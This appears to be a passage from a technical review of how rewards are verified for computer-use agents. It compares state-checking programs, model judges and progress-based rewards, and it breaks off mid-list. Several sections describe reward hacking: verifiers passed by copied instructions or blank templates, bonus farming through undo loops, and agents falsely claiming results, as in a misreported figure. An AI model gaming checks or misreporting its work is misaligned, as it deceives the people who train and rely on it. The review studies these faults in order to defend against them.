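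### Repairing checks by running them

A reward program can pass its own tests and still fail on a real attempt. In *OpenComputer*, Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026) look for such failures systematically. A coding agent writes one verifier module for each of 33 desktop applications, with commands that report parts of the application's state, such as bookmarks, document contents or preferences. Each task combines several of these commands into checks, about seven on average, and the reward is the fraction of checks that pass. Many tasks share the same commands, so fixing one command improves many rewards.

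The coding agent first tests the module on the real application, including cases where the check should fail. A strong agent then attempts about 15 simple practice tasks per application, and the system stores the final state from each. The verifier scores that state, and a language model separately assesses every criterion from the trajectory and the final state. When the two disagree, the system works out which one is at fault. It ignores disagreements that it attributes to a failure by the agent, and uses the rest to revise the checking code or its documentation. It may not change the task, the expected outcome or the stored state, so it can't remove a disagreement by redefining success. It then runs the revised verifier on the same state again.

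In a test with 450 practice tasks, the verifier and the model disagreed on 159. Wei and colleagues attributed 76 of these disagreements to errors in the verifier, so about one task in six had a faulty check, even after the initial testing and with simple tasks. The procedure repaired 68 of the 76, most on the first try. Agreement between the verifier and human annotators rose from 85.2% to 94.1% on a separate set of 120 attempts.

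On the same 120 attempts, the repaired verifier agreed with the human verdict 113 times and a model judge agreed 95 times. Many of the judge's mistakes involved details hard to see in a screenshot, such as two words typed into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring cells. The judge could still help repair the verifier, despite being less accurate, because it only had to flag places worth investigating.

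However, the procedure finds an error only where the verifier and the model disagree, so it misses mistakes that both make. Practice runs will also probably expose checks that reject good work more readily than checks that accept bad work, because only a failed attempt can reveal the second kind, and strong agents mostly succeed at easy tasks.

### Near misses

Accepting bad work is the more common fault, at least in the audits that tested for it. In *Who Grades the Graders?* (Shi, Sharma et al., 2026), Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, examined its own checks for office work in finance, law and engineering. The researchers had coding models generate 603 checking programs, all of which gave the reference answer a perfect score. For 38 tasks, they then changed the most important number in the deliverable, an error that would make the document useless in practice. None of the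 38 programs failed the altered document. Twenty-five gave it full marks, and the other 13 lowered the score by only 0.4% to 10.7%, because the wrong number was one item among many in a weighted average.

This is a small sample of one company's drafts, and Scale has an interest in showing that good verifiers are hard to make, but zero out of 38 leaves little doubt about these particular programs. It also shows that a perfect score for the reference answer proves little about a verifier. CUA-Gym's loop is somewhat stricter because it also requires the starting state to score 0, but it doesn't test nearly correct attempts, which fall between those two states.

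Shi and colleagues describe several other faults, without giving rates for them:

- Some checks search for the right numbers anywhere in the output, so a heap of unlabelled figures can pass.
- Others reward overlap with expected wording, and an agent can score by copying out the instruction.
- A blank template or an unedited original sometimes scores over 80%.
- Errors in the reference file, or a check that is sensitive to capital letters, penalise correct work.

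Similar problems turn up outside Scale. *Veritas* (2026), which presents a tool for generating verifiers, also audits the official verifiers of six benchmarks by running deliberately constructed answers through them. In Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work, 27 of 82 tasks accepted a wrong answer or rejected a correct one. In τ²-bench, where customer-service agents change records in a database, 33 of 146 tasks accepted an agent that came close to the right result, though they rejected one that did nothing. In another 24, an agent could pass the database comparison by doing nothing. Terminal-Bench 4.0, which covers command-line work, did better, with 6 of 66 tasks accepting a corrupted output. The audit found errors in both directions, but most came from verifiers being too lenient.

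Shi and colleagues recommend deliberately corrupting a correct answer and confirming that the score drops before anyone uses the check. For the meeting request, a developer could prepare three calendars that should fail: one with the event on Friday at 11:00, one with the Thursday event still in place, and one in which an attendee has received the old time.

They also recommend combining the itemised score with a few hard conditions that can set the whole reward to zero. Suppose the meeting check had 20 equally weighted items, and one agent told the attendees the wrong time while another made two trivial formatting mistakes. A plain average gives the first agent 0.95 and the second 0.90, so group-relative training would favour the agent that gave the wrong time.

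### Where state checks fall short

Automatic construction has made checks easier to write, but developers still need to look for errors in them, and the checks only work if developers have access to the state. They usually have it for software they built or installed themselves, but not for someone else's live website, because they can't access its database.

Some results are also hard to check with code, even with full access. Wei and colleagues give the example of a diagram in which an arrow should connect two boxes. A program can confirm that the arrow and the boxes exist, but may not be able to tell whether the arrow visibly joins them. Wei and colleagues found 17 generated tasks with at least one such criterion and left them out of the benchmark. That keeps the rewards reliable, but an agent trained only on tasks selected this way gets no practice at work whose quality depends on how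 it looks.

Correct solutions that the task's author didn't foresee are a persistent problem. In one OSWorld 2.0 task, which is close to the running example, the agent has to schedule a meeting by email and calendar. Shi and colleagues complain that an agent that succeeds by a slightly different route, or with a small variation in format or timing, gets the same zero as an agent that never tried. Their point about routes and formats is fair, but timing is less clear-cut. A meeting at 10:05 is not what the user asked for, and a check that accepted the difference would need a rule for when five minutes matter.

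There is little evidence on how often checks reject good work. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) examined 150 attempts that five benchmarks had scored as failures, and concluded that the evaluators were wrong often enough to matter. The error rate for each benchmark is very uncertain because the sample included only 23 to 57 attempts from each. The audit didn't examine attempts scored as successes, so it can't show whether checks reject good work more often than they accept bad work.

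The remaining problem is that the final state doesn't show how the agent reached it, and checking that state more carefully wouldn't help. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their rewards can't distinguish a clean edit from a destructive sequence that ends in the same state. An agent might delete the project meeting, restore it from the calendar's bin with all its replies, and then move it. The final calendar is correct, but for a few minutes the meeting didn't exist, and if the calendar sent out cancellations, some people may already have made other plans. The pseudocode above would accept this, because it allows new messages to attendees. It would also accept an agent that read the user's private correspondence in search of an address, if reading left no mark on the mailbox. To catch either behavior, the verifier needs a record of what happened during the attempt.

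## Rewards given by a model that judges the agent's work

A model judge is a language or vision-language model that assesses an attempt and returns a reward. It can review a recording of the whole attempt, so it can catch an agent that deletes a meeting and then restores it. It is also often the only option on live websites, where developers can't read the database to run a state check.

Browserbase, a company that runs web browsers for AI agents, did not use judges at first. Its developers wrote out the correct path through a static website step by step and scored agents against it. They gave this up because real tasks usually have several valid paths and real websites keep changing, so the reference paths took too much work to maintain and matched successful attempts less and less well. A judge can score an attempt without a reference path, but it needs evidence of what happened.

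### What a recording leaves out

Suppose the agent drags the project meeting to Friday at 10:00. A dialog appears with two options for updating the attendees, "Send" and "Don't send". The agent presses Enter, and the next screenshot shows the calendar with the meeting in its new place. The agent reports that it has told everyone, but the recording doesn't show which option Enter selected.

A judge that sees only the recording can't tell whether the message was sent. If it accepts this attempt, it will also accept identical-looking attempts in which no message went out, and if it rejects the attempt for lack of evidence, it will also reject attempts in which every attendee got the message. A better vision model wouldn't help, because both cases produce the same screenshots. Rejecting attempts that lack evidence also favours agents that open their Sent folder before they stop, which puts the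 evidence into the recording. But training can reinforce that habit only if some attempts already include it.

An inspecting judge takes over the computer after the agent stops. It can open the Sent folder, find the message, and compare its recipients with the attendee list. This shows whether the message went to every attendee, unless it later bounced. The judge needs access to the same account and the computer exactly as the agent left it. Inspection can also change the evidence. Opening an email marks it as read, and a careless judge might send a draft that the agent left unsent, completing the task itself.

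### The Universal Verifier

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes the Universal Verifier, the judge that Microsoft uses for live websites. It reads the recording and does not interact with the website. Its developers tried to fix particular mistakes they had seen in earlier judges. Many of these mistakes came from the rubric, the list of criteria that the judge scores.

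A language model writes the rubric from the instruction alone, before any model has looked at the attempt. In early versions, a single model call wrote the criteria and scored them, and the criteria tended to fit whatever the agent had done. For the meeting request, the rubric might look like this:

- Find the project meeting on Thursday (2 points).
- Move that meeting to Friday at 10:00 (3 points).
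- Tell its attendees the new time (3 points).

Models that write rubrics often add requirements that the user never mentioned. In one task, the user asked for a live music event and songs by its performers. The old rubric also required the ticket price, a link to the event and links to the songs, so a good attempt scored 5 out of 9 and failed. Without those three criteria, it scored 5 out of 6 and passed. In the meeting rubric, a criterion such as "explains why the meeting moved" would unfairly lower scores in the same way.

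The criteria also must not overlap, or the agent will lose points several times for one mistake. In another of Rosset and colleagues' examples, the agent had to find the member of two pop groups with the longest last name and report his net worth. It picked Timberlake, although Kirkpatrick is longer. The verifier deducted points for the choice of person but not for the net worth, which the agent had looked up correctly for Timberlake. Similarly, an agent that moves Thursday's budget meeting by mistake and emails the people invited to it would lose 2 of the 8 points above, before any deduction for the disruption it caused.

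Some criteria apply only under certain conditions. If the instruction had included "or to Monday if Friday is full", the rubric would contain a criterion for each day, and the verifier would check whether Friday was full and drop the criterion that didn't apply.

#### Two scores for each attempt

A process score of 0.75 for moving the wrong meeting would be a strange final verdict, so the Universal Verifier also gives a separate outcome score. The process score is

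process score = points earned / points available,

counting only the criteria that apply. The outcome score is 1 if a reasonable user would consider the task done and 0 otherwise. The agent that moved the budget meeting gets an outcome score of 0.

The process and outcome scores are meant to differ mainly when something outside the agent's control blocks the task. Rosset and colleagues count login pages without credentials, CAPTCHAs, sold-out products and closed businesses as uncontrollable. Controllable failures include choosing the wrong item, inventing information, skipping a required step and giving up after one try. If the mail website is down and the agent says so clearly, it can get full marks for process, but its outcome score is still 0 because the attendees haven't been told.

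Suppose the mail website is down during all eight training attempts in a group. The outcome scores are all 0, so the agent learns nothing from them, while the process scores can still separate an attempt that moved the right meeting from one that moved the wrong meeting. But a developer who rewarded only the process score would be rewarding the agent for reporting blocked websites, so the verifier also has to check whether those reports are true.

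#### Finding evidence in a long recording

A long attempt may contain dozens of screenshots, and the important one may be in the middle. A judge model that is given only the last few can miss the screen where the agent chose the wrong recipient. If the model is given every screenshot in one call, it may overlook a small detail among so many images.

The Universal Verifier first scores each screenshot's relevance to each criterion. For each criterion, it keeps the few highest-scoring screenshots, preferring later ones in a tie, and a model extracts the evidence from them. In the meeting example, it would match the calendar screenshots to the first two criteria and any mail screenshots to the third. A typical attempt with 47 screenshots and three criteria takes 65 model calls, many of which can run at the same time.

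The verifier then scores the attempt against the rubric twice, once from the agent's text and actions and once with the screenshots. A difference between the two scores can reveal a false claim. In one attempt, the agent opened the right research abstract, which reported a 2.8% improvement, but told the user it was 6.2%. When the agent's claims and the screenshots disagree, the verifier relies on the screenshots.

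Another pass checks for side effects that no rubric could list in advance, such as the agent adding an item to a shopping cart when the user had only asked for a comparison. Finally, the verifier judges the outcome. Developers can run the last few steps several times and use the median process score and the majority verdict on the outcome.

None of this recovers evidence that was never recorded. The Universal Verifier would probably reject the attempt for the meeting with the ambiguous dialog, because under its rules a claim without evidence is a failure. That verdict would be wrong if the message had been sent.

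### How often the verifier and people agree

Rosset and colleagues tested the verifier on two sets of attempts by Fara-7B, a small web agent from Microsoft. In-house experts labelled the first set, which has 140 attempts at WebTailBench tasks. Annotators managed by Browserbase labelled the second, which has 106 attempts at Online-Mind2Web tasks, with at least two people labelling each attempt.

The Universal Verifier was compared with two earlier judges. The WebVoyager judge gets the agent's final answer and up to 30 screenshots, but not the list of actions. WebJudge extracts key points from the instruction, selects a few relevant screenshots and reads all the actions, but ignores the final answer because the agent may have made it up. Both judges originally used older models, so the comparison also includes versions that run on GPT-5.2, the same model as the Universal Verifier.

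The table gives agreement as Cohen's κ, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Correcting for chance matters when most attempts fail, because a judge that rejected everything would still agree with people most of the time.

| Judge and model | False positives, 140 attempts | False negatives, 140 attempts | κ, 140 attempts | False positives, 106 attempts | False negatives, 106 attempts | κ, 106 attempts |
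|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 0.31 | 60% | 12% | 0.13 |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 0.43 | 28% | 18% | 0.36 |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 0.44 | 40% | 12% | 0.26 |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 0.33 | 26% | 29% | 0.31 |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 0.64 | 8% | 31% | 0.58 |

The Universal Verifier rarely accepts a failed attempt, but it rejects almost a third of the successful ones. It is therefore better suited to filtering demonstrations than to reinforcement learning, where the agent would get no reward for the successful attempts it rejects.

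Rosset and colleagues attribute the Universal Verifier's advantage to its design rather than its model. The table only partly supports this. Switching the WebVoyager judge to GPT-5.2 cuts its false positives on the 140 attempts from 45% to 10%, most of the way to the Universal Verifier's 1%. But the newer model also makes that judge reject far more good work, which the Universal Verifier's design seems largely to avoid. The gap is smaller on the other set, where the factor 1 − f − m, the share of a real improvement that survives in the average reward, is 0.61 for the Universal Verifier and 0.54 for the upgraded WebVoyager judge.

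During development, κ rose from near zero to a peak of about 0.7 over 32 experiments. The peak somewhat overstates the verifier's performance, because the team developed the verifier on the same 140 attempts used to measure κ, and three repeated runs averaged 0.64. In later experiments, κ varied from 0.64 to 0.71 with identical instructions, so a single high result is weak evidence.

The 106 attempts are a better test because they came from outside the team, but the κ of 0.58 uses labels that annotators could change after seeing the verifier's verdict and reasoning. With the labels they gave before seeing the verdict, κ was only 0.39, and the verifier rejected 62% of the attempts that people had called successful. The κ between two people judging by themselves was 0.57.

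This weakens the claim that the verifier agrees with people as often as they agree with one another. Raw agreement supports the claim (79% with the verifier and about 80% between people), but κ supports it only after people have read the verifier's reasoning. After reading it, the annotators changed 34 outcome judgments, 31 of them from success to failure. They may have deferred to a confident explanation, or they may have missed real errors the first time. One annotator described several convincing examples of missed errors, including a case where the agent had found the right list of maps but never gave it to the user. Probably both happened, and the experiment can't separate them.

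The choice of judge also greatly affects published results. The WebVoyager benchmark's own judge gave Fara-7B a success rate of 74.6%, while the Universal Verifier gave it 37.9% for nearly the same attempts. For an agent based on GPT-5, the two rates were 90.6% and 71.0%.

Browserbase calls the Universal Verifier the first verifier accurate enough to trust as a reward model. The company helped test it and sells a product built on it. The paper's experiments measure agreement but don't train an agent, so they can't show whether an agent would learn to exploit the verifier's mistakes.

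### Other tests of judges

AgentRewardBench, an earlier test, contains 1,302 attempts by four agents on five web benchmarks, labeled by experts. According to Rosset and colleagues, none of the judges tested on it had a precision above 70%, so at least 30% of the attempts each judge accepted were labeled failures. Some of the human labels may also be wrong. When an expert on Rosset's team re-examined 30 attempts labeled as successes, 8 looked like failures. In one, the user asked for an item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but the agent chose one whose picture showed a phone screen.

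Two newer benchmarks cover computer use more broadly. *CUARewardBench* (2025) represents each state by a single screenshot. Most judges work this way, but it means they can't use anything the screen didn't show. *OSReward* (2026) collects attempts by several agents across platforms, with human labels checked in several stages, and includes a separate set of hard cases. It reports that vision-language judges share a bias in how strict or lenient they are. If several judges lean the same way, voting won't cancel the error. The project also trained two open judges, with 9 and 35 billion parameters, and reports that they match commercial judges at much lower cost.

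The criteria can also be adapted to the kind of task. *Task-Adaptive Rubrics for GUI Reward Modeling* (Xiong, Hu et al., 2026) describes AdaptRubric, in which a model first assigns the instruction to one of eight categories, such as deleting, communicating or transferring something. Each category has a fixed rubric that lists what to verify and the usual pitfalls. The communication rubric includes the recipient, the channel and confirmation that the message was sent. A model may then add up to two checks based on explicit words in the instruction. For the meeting request, these could be "Friday at 10:00" and "every attendee".

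These additions help catch near misses. In one attempt, the agent had to set the line length in VS Code to 50 but set a related option to 50 instead. Judges that looked mainly for the number accepted the attempt, but AdaptRubric rejected it.

Xiong and colleagues tested AdaptRubric on 1,409 attempts from Ubuntu, Android, Windows, macOS and the web, about half of them successful. Across eight judge models, with at most ten screenshots per attempt, its accuracy averaged 86.7%. Under the same conditions, ZeroGUI's screenshot-based judge averaged 85.0%, and OS-Themis, which divides an attempt into milestones, averaged 82.7%. With one of the eight models, removing both levels of AdaptRubric's rubric reduced accuracy from 86.9% to 81.5%. AdaptRubric needs only three model calls per attempt.

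An 8-billion-parameter agent trained on phone tasks with AdaptRubric's rewards, using group-relative training, reached a success rate of 23.93%, up 4.23 percentage points from 19.70%. This is good evidence that rewards from a judge can help, but weak evidence that AdaptRubric is the best judge. The ZeroGUI and OS-Themis judges each produced a gain of 2.52 points, and a simpler judge called DigiRL produced 3.38. AdaptRubric's lead over DigiRL is 0.85 points, the same size as the uncertainty reported for AdaptRubric's result. The category rubrics also came partly from attempts in MobileWorld, where the agent was trained, and the 19.70% starting score comes from another team's paper.

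### Judges that inspect the computer

An inspecting judge has to decide what to check and when it has seen enough. Suppose a user wants speaker notes on every slide of a presentation. One slide without notes is enough to prove failure, so the judge should look for one and stop. In an example from Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *VeriCUA*, GPT-5.4 asked for a comparison of all the slides one by one, kept scrolling and never reached a verdict. (This is a different team from the one behind CUA-GYM, despite the shared surnames.)

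VeriCUA uses two models to judge an agent's attempt. The Judge reads the task, the agent's actions and the latest screenshots, then writes a list of checks. It marks each check as satisfied, violated or unresolved. If any check is violated, the attempt fails, and if all are satisfied, it succeeds. Otherwise the Judge can send the unresolved checks, up to twice, to a second model, the Probe, which operates the computer and reports what it finds. The Probe has instructions not to complete or repair the agent's work.

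For the meeting, the Judge might mark the new time as satisfied and the messages as unresolved. "Open the Sent folder and check for a message about the project meeting with the time Friday 10:00" would then be a much better request than "Check whether the attendees know", which doesn't specify where the Probe should look. In a real case, the Judge had to find out whether a presentation feature was disabled. When the Judge named the menu that held the setting, the Probe needed two steps. When GPT-5.4 named only the feature, the Probe took nine steps and didn't find it.

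#### Why a bigger model didn't help much

Without extra training, three very different models agreed with the benchmarks' own programs at nearly the same average rate: 69.58% for a 4-billion-parameter model, 69.62% for Kimi-K2.6 and 68.13% for GPT-5.4. Adding worked examples to the two larger models' instructions changed little.

Zhizhou Wang and colleagues explain this by saying that a check's value becomes clear only when someone carries it out, because the instruction doesn't specify where an application keeps the relevant setting or whether the Probe can reach it. This is plausible, but the average combines platforms with very different results. On OSWorld's desktop tasks, GPT-5.4 reached 81.88% and the 4-billion-parameter model 73.73%. On MobileWorld's phone tasks, the 4-billion-parameter model did better, with 73.50% against 64.00% for GPT-5.4. Models with 2 and 1 billion parameters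 averaged only 62.16% and 50.51%. A larger model therefore helps on some platforms but isn't a dependable solution.

The team therefore trained the Judge, but couldn't use group-relative training, which needs several attempts from the same starting state. The Judge starts from the state an agent left behind, which may include unsaved edits or an open dialog. Repeating the agent's actions may not reproduce that state, and the Probe's actions change it. So the Judge gets one attempt per state, and training compares its reward with the average for a batch of different tasks.

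The Judge receives the highest reward for a correct verdict without using the Probe and a somewhat smaller reward for a correct one with it. A wrong verdict brings a larger penalty if the Judge didn't use the Probe first, and failing to reach a verdict brings the largest. Before this stage, the team trained the Judge to imitate successful inspections by Kimi-K2.6.

Training raised the small Judge's average agreement from 69.58% to 74.08%, although it was trained only on OSWorld. On OSWorld itself, it agreed with the benchmark's programs 82.00% of the time, about the same as GPT-5.4 without training, while the Probe processed less than half as much text. When the trained Judge couldn't use the Probe to inspect the live computer, its agreement on OSWorld was 74.09%. Most of the improvement from using the Probe came from the first inspection.

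#### What its reward added in training

Zhizhou Wang and colleagues then used the trained Judge's rewards to train a 4-billion-parameter agent. The share of 280 OSWorld tasks that the agent solved at least once in four attempts rose from 43.93% to 47.14%. With rewards from the untrained Judge it rose to 45.71%, and with rewards from ZeroGUI's judge it rose to 45.36%.

The 3.21-point improvement amounts to 9 of 280 tasks, and the lead over ZeroGUI's judge is 5 tasks. The agent also improved by 5.40 points, or 4 tasks, on the 74 tasks involving several applications, which it hadn't practised. The results are encouraging, but the numbers are too small to rank the judges with confidence.

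During this training, the Judge agreed with the benchmark's programs on 81.4% of attempts and rejected only 4.6% of the successful ones. Since 18.6% of its verdicts were wrong, it must have accepted more than 18.6% of the failed attempts. The agent still improved, as the theory for random errors predicts. The Judge used the Probe on only about 4% of attempts, so nearly all the rewards came from the recording.

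### Starting with the recording

VAGEN, an inspecting judge from Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, makes the order of work explicit. A language model first summarises what the agent did and removes its plans and opinions, which may contain mistakes. The judge then proceeds from cheap evidence to expensive evidence:

1. It looks at the final screenshot and the summary, and stops if they settle the matter.
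2. If they don't, it chooses earlier screenshots to examine.
3. If the answer is still unclear, it runs commands or operates the computer itself.

For the meeting request, the final screenshot would confirm the new time. The screenshot of the dialog might show which button the agent selected, and if not, the judge would look in the Sent folder. Earlier judges that could inspect the computer tended to do so before checking the recording, even when the recording already contained the answer.

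Cui and colleagues had people label two agents' attempts at 361 OSWorld-Verified tasks. VAGEN, a judge with tools for inspecting the computer, agreed with the human labels on 92.9% of the strong agent's attempts and 93.4% of the weak agent's. The best judge that only read recordings agreed on 84.7% and 86.7%, and ProRe, an earlier judge that also inspects the computer, agreed on 87.3% and 88.4%. All the judges used Claude Sonnet 4.5. Removing VAGEN's inspection tools lowered its agreement with the benchmark's programs by about 5 percentage points.

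Inspection isn't cheap. VAGEN took 17.4 steps on average to judge an attempt by the strong agent, which itself needed 28.5 steps per task.

*Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compares reading and inspecting on office tasks much like the running example. It introduces a judge called Gandalf, which decides for each criterion which files to open and which tools to use. Gandalf works inside the agent's environment but can't alter the agent's work. One of the paper's datasets contains 396 criteria from 24 tasks, such as managing a schedule or coordinating with contacts. For these tasks, the judge often has to check whether the agent sent a message or created an event.

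Gandalf was wrong on 5.3% of these criteria. AutoRubric, which only reads the recording, was wrong on 7.6% and cost less than a fifth as much as Gandalf. Archipelago, which compares files before and after the attempt, was wrong on 21.8%. AutoRubric did well because the recording contained the agent's tool calls and their outputs. If an agent sends a message through a tool, the recording shows the recipient, the text and the mail system's reply. If an agent clicks through screens, the recording may show only a dialog closing, so AutoRubric's result probably doesn't apply to the ambiguous meeting attempt.

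On a larger set of 2,464 criteria from investment-banking tasks, Gandalf's error rate was only slightly lower than Archipelago's (9.2% versus 10.3%). Removing Gandalf's access to special data tools made no measurable difference, perhaps because the agent had already saved the relevant data in its files. So the value of inspection depends on how much the record already contains. Dücker and colleagues did not train an agent on Gandalf's verdicts, and their scheduling dataset isn't public, so others can't repeat the scheduling test.

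### Programs or judges

The CUA-GYM team uses programs rather than judges because it expects noise from judges to destabilise training, and it cites an ablation (a comparison with part of the method changed) from the ZeroGUI project. Gym-Anything's developers instead use judges with checklists, which lets them train agents on far more software than they could cover with programs.

The training results above show that noisy verdicts don't necessarily ruin training, which counts against a strong version of the CUA-GYM argument. Cui and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter agent on about 6,000 generated tasks, with a judge providing every reward. Its success rate on OSWorld-Verified rose from 22.4% to 34.3% with VAGEN as the judge and to 30.5% with ProRe. It also improved with every other judge they tried, including ZeroGUI's. AdaptRubric and VeriCUA produced smaller gains.

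But the results also support a weaker version of the argument. More accurate judges mostly produced better agents in these experiments, as one would expect if noise slows learning. The agents were also fairly small and started with low success rates, and an agent that still has simple things to learn may gain from a reward too crude to help a more capable agent. Longer training would also give an agent more chances to find judge errors that it can trigger repeatedly.

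Programs that check an agent's work also make mistakes. Of the strong agent's attempts that VAGEN accepted, the benchmark's programs confirmed 79.2% and people confirmed 94.0%. So, on balance, people overruled a program's rejection for about 15% of these attempts. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the screen often doesn't show the relevant files or settings, so some of those people may have been too lenient. Even so, the comparison suggests that measuring good judges against OSWorld's programs understates their accuracy.

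In the OpenComputer tests, repaired checking programs agreed with people more often than a model judge did. A program also takes almost no compute to run once it is written, while the Universal Verifier would need about 520 model calls to score a group of eight typical attempts.

None of these experiments settles the dispute, because none trains the same agent on the same tasks twice, once with rewards from programs and once with rewards from a judge. Zhizhou Wang and colleagues could have done this, because their OSWorld tasks already had such programs, but they compared only judges. The gains from CUA-GYM's programs can't be directly compared with those from VAGEN either, because the agents, tasks and amounts of training were all different.

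For now, the choice between a program and a judge depends mainly on access and on the kind of success the user wants. A program that can read the calendar is better for confirming that the project meeting starts on Friday at 10:00, while a judge is better for deciding whether "see you at ten on Friday instead" tells the attendees what they need to know. On a live mail website, a program may not be available, and the quality of the reward then depends on whether the judge can open the Sent folder.

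## Rewards for single steps and partial progress

An outcome reward arrives once, after the agent has stopped, whether a program or a judge computes it. An agent might take forty actions to move the meeting and write to the attendees, and make only one mistake, choosing "Don't send" in a dialog at the thirty-first. Group-relative training then makes all forty actions less likely. Working out which actions deserve credit or blame is called credit assignment. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents for long tasks, treats it as a central technical problem in training them, because a single final reward gives less information about each step as attempts get longer.

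Developers have tried several ways to get more information from each attempt. Partial credit scores the final state between 0 and 1, but this is still one number for the whole attempt. A progress estimate scores every state in the attempt, and an action earns reward if it raises that score. A step judgement rates the action itself, such as a click on "Send". Progress estimates and step judgements are both process rewards. Unlike partial credit, they can give different rewards to different actions in the same attempt.

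### Partial credit when every attempt fails

Suppose an agent has to move the project meeting from Thursday at 14:00 to Friday at 10:00, and a state check gives 0.25 for each of four conditions: the meeting appears on Friday, it starts at 10:00, it is gone from the Thursday slot, and every attendee has received the new time. None of the agent's four attempts meets all four conditions, so with a pass/fail reward every advantage is 0. The graded scores have a mean of 0.4375 and a standard deviation of about 0.21, which gives the advantages in the table. The last two columns show the same attempts when the message to attendees counts for half the score and the three calendar conditions share the other half.

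| What the agent did | Score | Advantage | Score if the message counts for half | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied the meeting to Friday at 14:00 | 0.25 | −0.90 | 0.17 | −1.51 |
| Moved it to Friday but left it at 14:00 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.33 | −0.30 |
| Emailed everyone the new time but didn't move it | 0.25 | −0.90 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Moved it to Friday at 10:00 but told nobody | 0.75 | 1.51 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

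The user asked the agent to move the meeting and tell the attendees, but three of the four conditions concern the calendar. With equal weights, training therefore most strongly reinforces moving the meeting without telling anyone, and it discourages the only attempt that wrote to the attendees.

A complete attempt would still score highest under either weighting. If one attempt in a later group did both jobs and the other three only moved the meeting, the complete one would get an advantage of +1.73. But by then the agent may have almost stopped writing to attendees. Once all four attempts move the meeting and tell nobody, they all score 0.75 and the advantages are zero again. The weights therefore affect which half of the task the agent keeps doing long enough to combine it with the other half. Graded checks like those in CUA-GYM and OpenComputer have the same risk.

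In *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026) warn that naive rewards for partial progress are often biased and lead to suboptimal policies. They propose an unbiased form that rewards progress segment by segment, using one reference trajectory per task. It improved results on very hard mathematics problems where outcome rewards did not. A single reference trajectory may suit computer tasks less well, because they can usually be completed in more than one way.

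### Bonuses that an agent can farm

A simple way to reward progress during the attempt is to give a bonus for each advance, but the agent can then collect the same bonus repeatedly. Suppose dragging the event from Thursday to Friday earns 0.5 because it meets two of the four conditions. The agent can drag the event to Friday, undo the change and drag it again, collecting the bonus 25 times in 50 steps. This gives it a total of 12.5, while finishing the task earns only 1.

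Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known "bugs" in such reward schemes to bonuses of the wrong form. Their solution, potential-based shaping, starts from a function Φ, the potential, which assigns a number to every state. For a move from state s to state s′, the developer adds

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the ordinary reward. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. If Φ is the graded score with equal weights and γ = 1, dragging the event to Friday earns 0.5 and undoing it costs 0.5, so the agent gains nothing by repeating the pair.

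The same cancellation happens over a whole attempt. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives the total for an attempt of T steps. The bonus at step t counts with weight γ^t, so every potential between the first state and the last appears twice with opposite signs, and

total added reward = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0)

All attempts at the task share the starting state s_0, so if the final potential is zero, the added reward totals the same constant for every policy, and the best policy does not change. For tasks that never end, a γ below 1 and a bounded Φ make the final term vanish. A step within a loop can still earn a positive bonus, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, but going round the loop cannot raise the total. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves that, without more knowledge of the task, any other form of added reward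 except a simple rescaling may change the best policy.

The requirement that the final potential be zero matters because computer tasks end. Suppose the potential is a graded score from 0 to 1. One method always stops at 0.75, while another completes the task 30% of the time and otherwise changes nothing. A pass/fail reward alone favours the second method, by 0.3 to 0. If the final potential stays in the total, the first method gets 0.75. The second gets 0.3 × (1 + 1) = 0.6, with 1 for passing and 1 for the final potential, so training favours the method that never completes the task. Setting the final potential to zero removes this preference, because the agent loses its accumulated 0.75 when it stops.

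However, potential-based shaping doesn't help when the algorithm compares the total rewards of whole attempts in a group. With γ = 1 and a final potential of zero, shaping changes every total by −Φ(s_0). The group mean changes by the same amount, so every advantage stays the same, and the four failed attempts in the table again have advantages of zero. Partial credit gives them different advantages, but only by changing what training maximises. Potential-based shaping can help only if the algorithm assigns credit by step, so that the drag and the undo receive different signals.

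### A model that estimates progress

For most tasks, nobody has written a potential function. *ProgRM* (2025), from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, describes an early attempt to learn one for agents that operate graphical interfaces. At each step, a model estimates what fraction of the task is complete, and the reward is the increase in that estimate. This is a potential difference with γ = 1, but the final potential is not set to zero, so the undiscounted rewards add up to the final progress estimate minus the initial one.

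The training labels come from successful attempts. An algorithm groups attempts with similar actions and extracts the longest sequence of actions that each group has in common, called a recipe. It then matches any other attempt to the recipe that fits best. If the recipe has five actions and the attempt has reached the third, its progress is 0.6 until it reaches the fourth. The labels give no credit for repeating an action. However, they also don't deduct credit when an action is undone, so an agent that moves the meeting to Friday and then moves it back would keep its credit.

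The experiment used the WikiHow app on Android, with 427 training tasks and 150 test tasks. After imitation training, the agent succeeded on 56.00% of the test tasks. Reinforcement learning raised this to 58.67% with an outcome reward model and to 59.33% with ProgRM using recipe labels, a difference of one task. When the labels came from the benchmark's milestones instead, ProgRM reached 62.00%, five tasks more than the outcome model. Longer training raised that version to 67.33%, but the outcome model has no matching longer run.

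Even the five-task difference may be due to the outcome model's much lower accuracy rather than to denser rewards. The outcome model wrongly accepted about 53% of failed attempts, compared with 18% for ProgRM with recipe labels and 3.5% with milestone labels.

### Judging actions in states the agent reaches

Group-relative training can work on single steps if the agent tries several actions from the same state. On a live website this would mean returning to that state again and again, which is slow and often impossible. He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *PRO-CUA*, avoid the problem by having a model judge the actions without executing them:

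1. The current agent attempts 256 web tasks, with at most 20 steps each, and the system saves the states it passes through.
2. At each saved state, the agent proposes a group of new actions.
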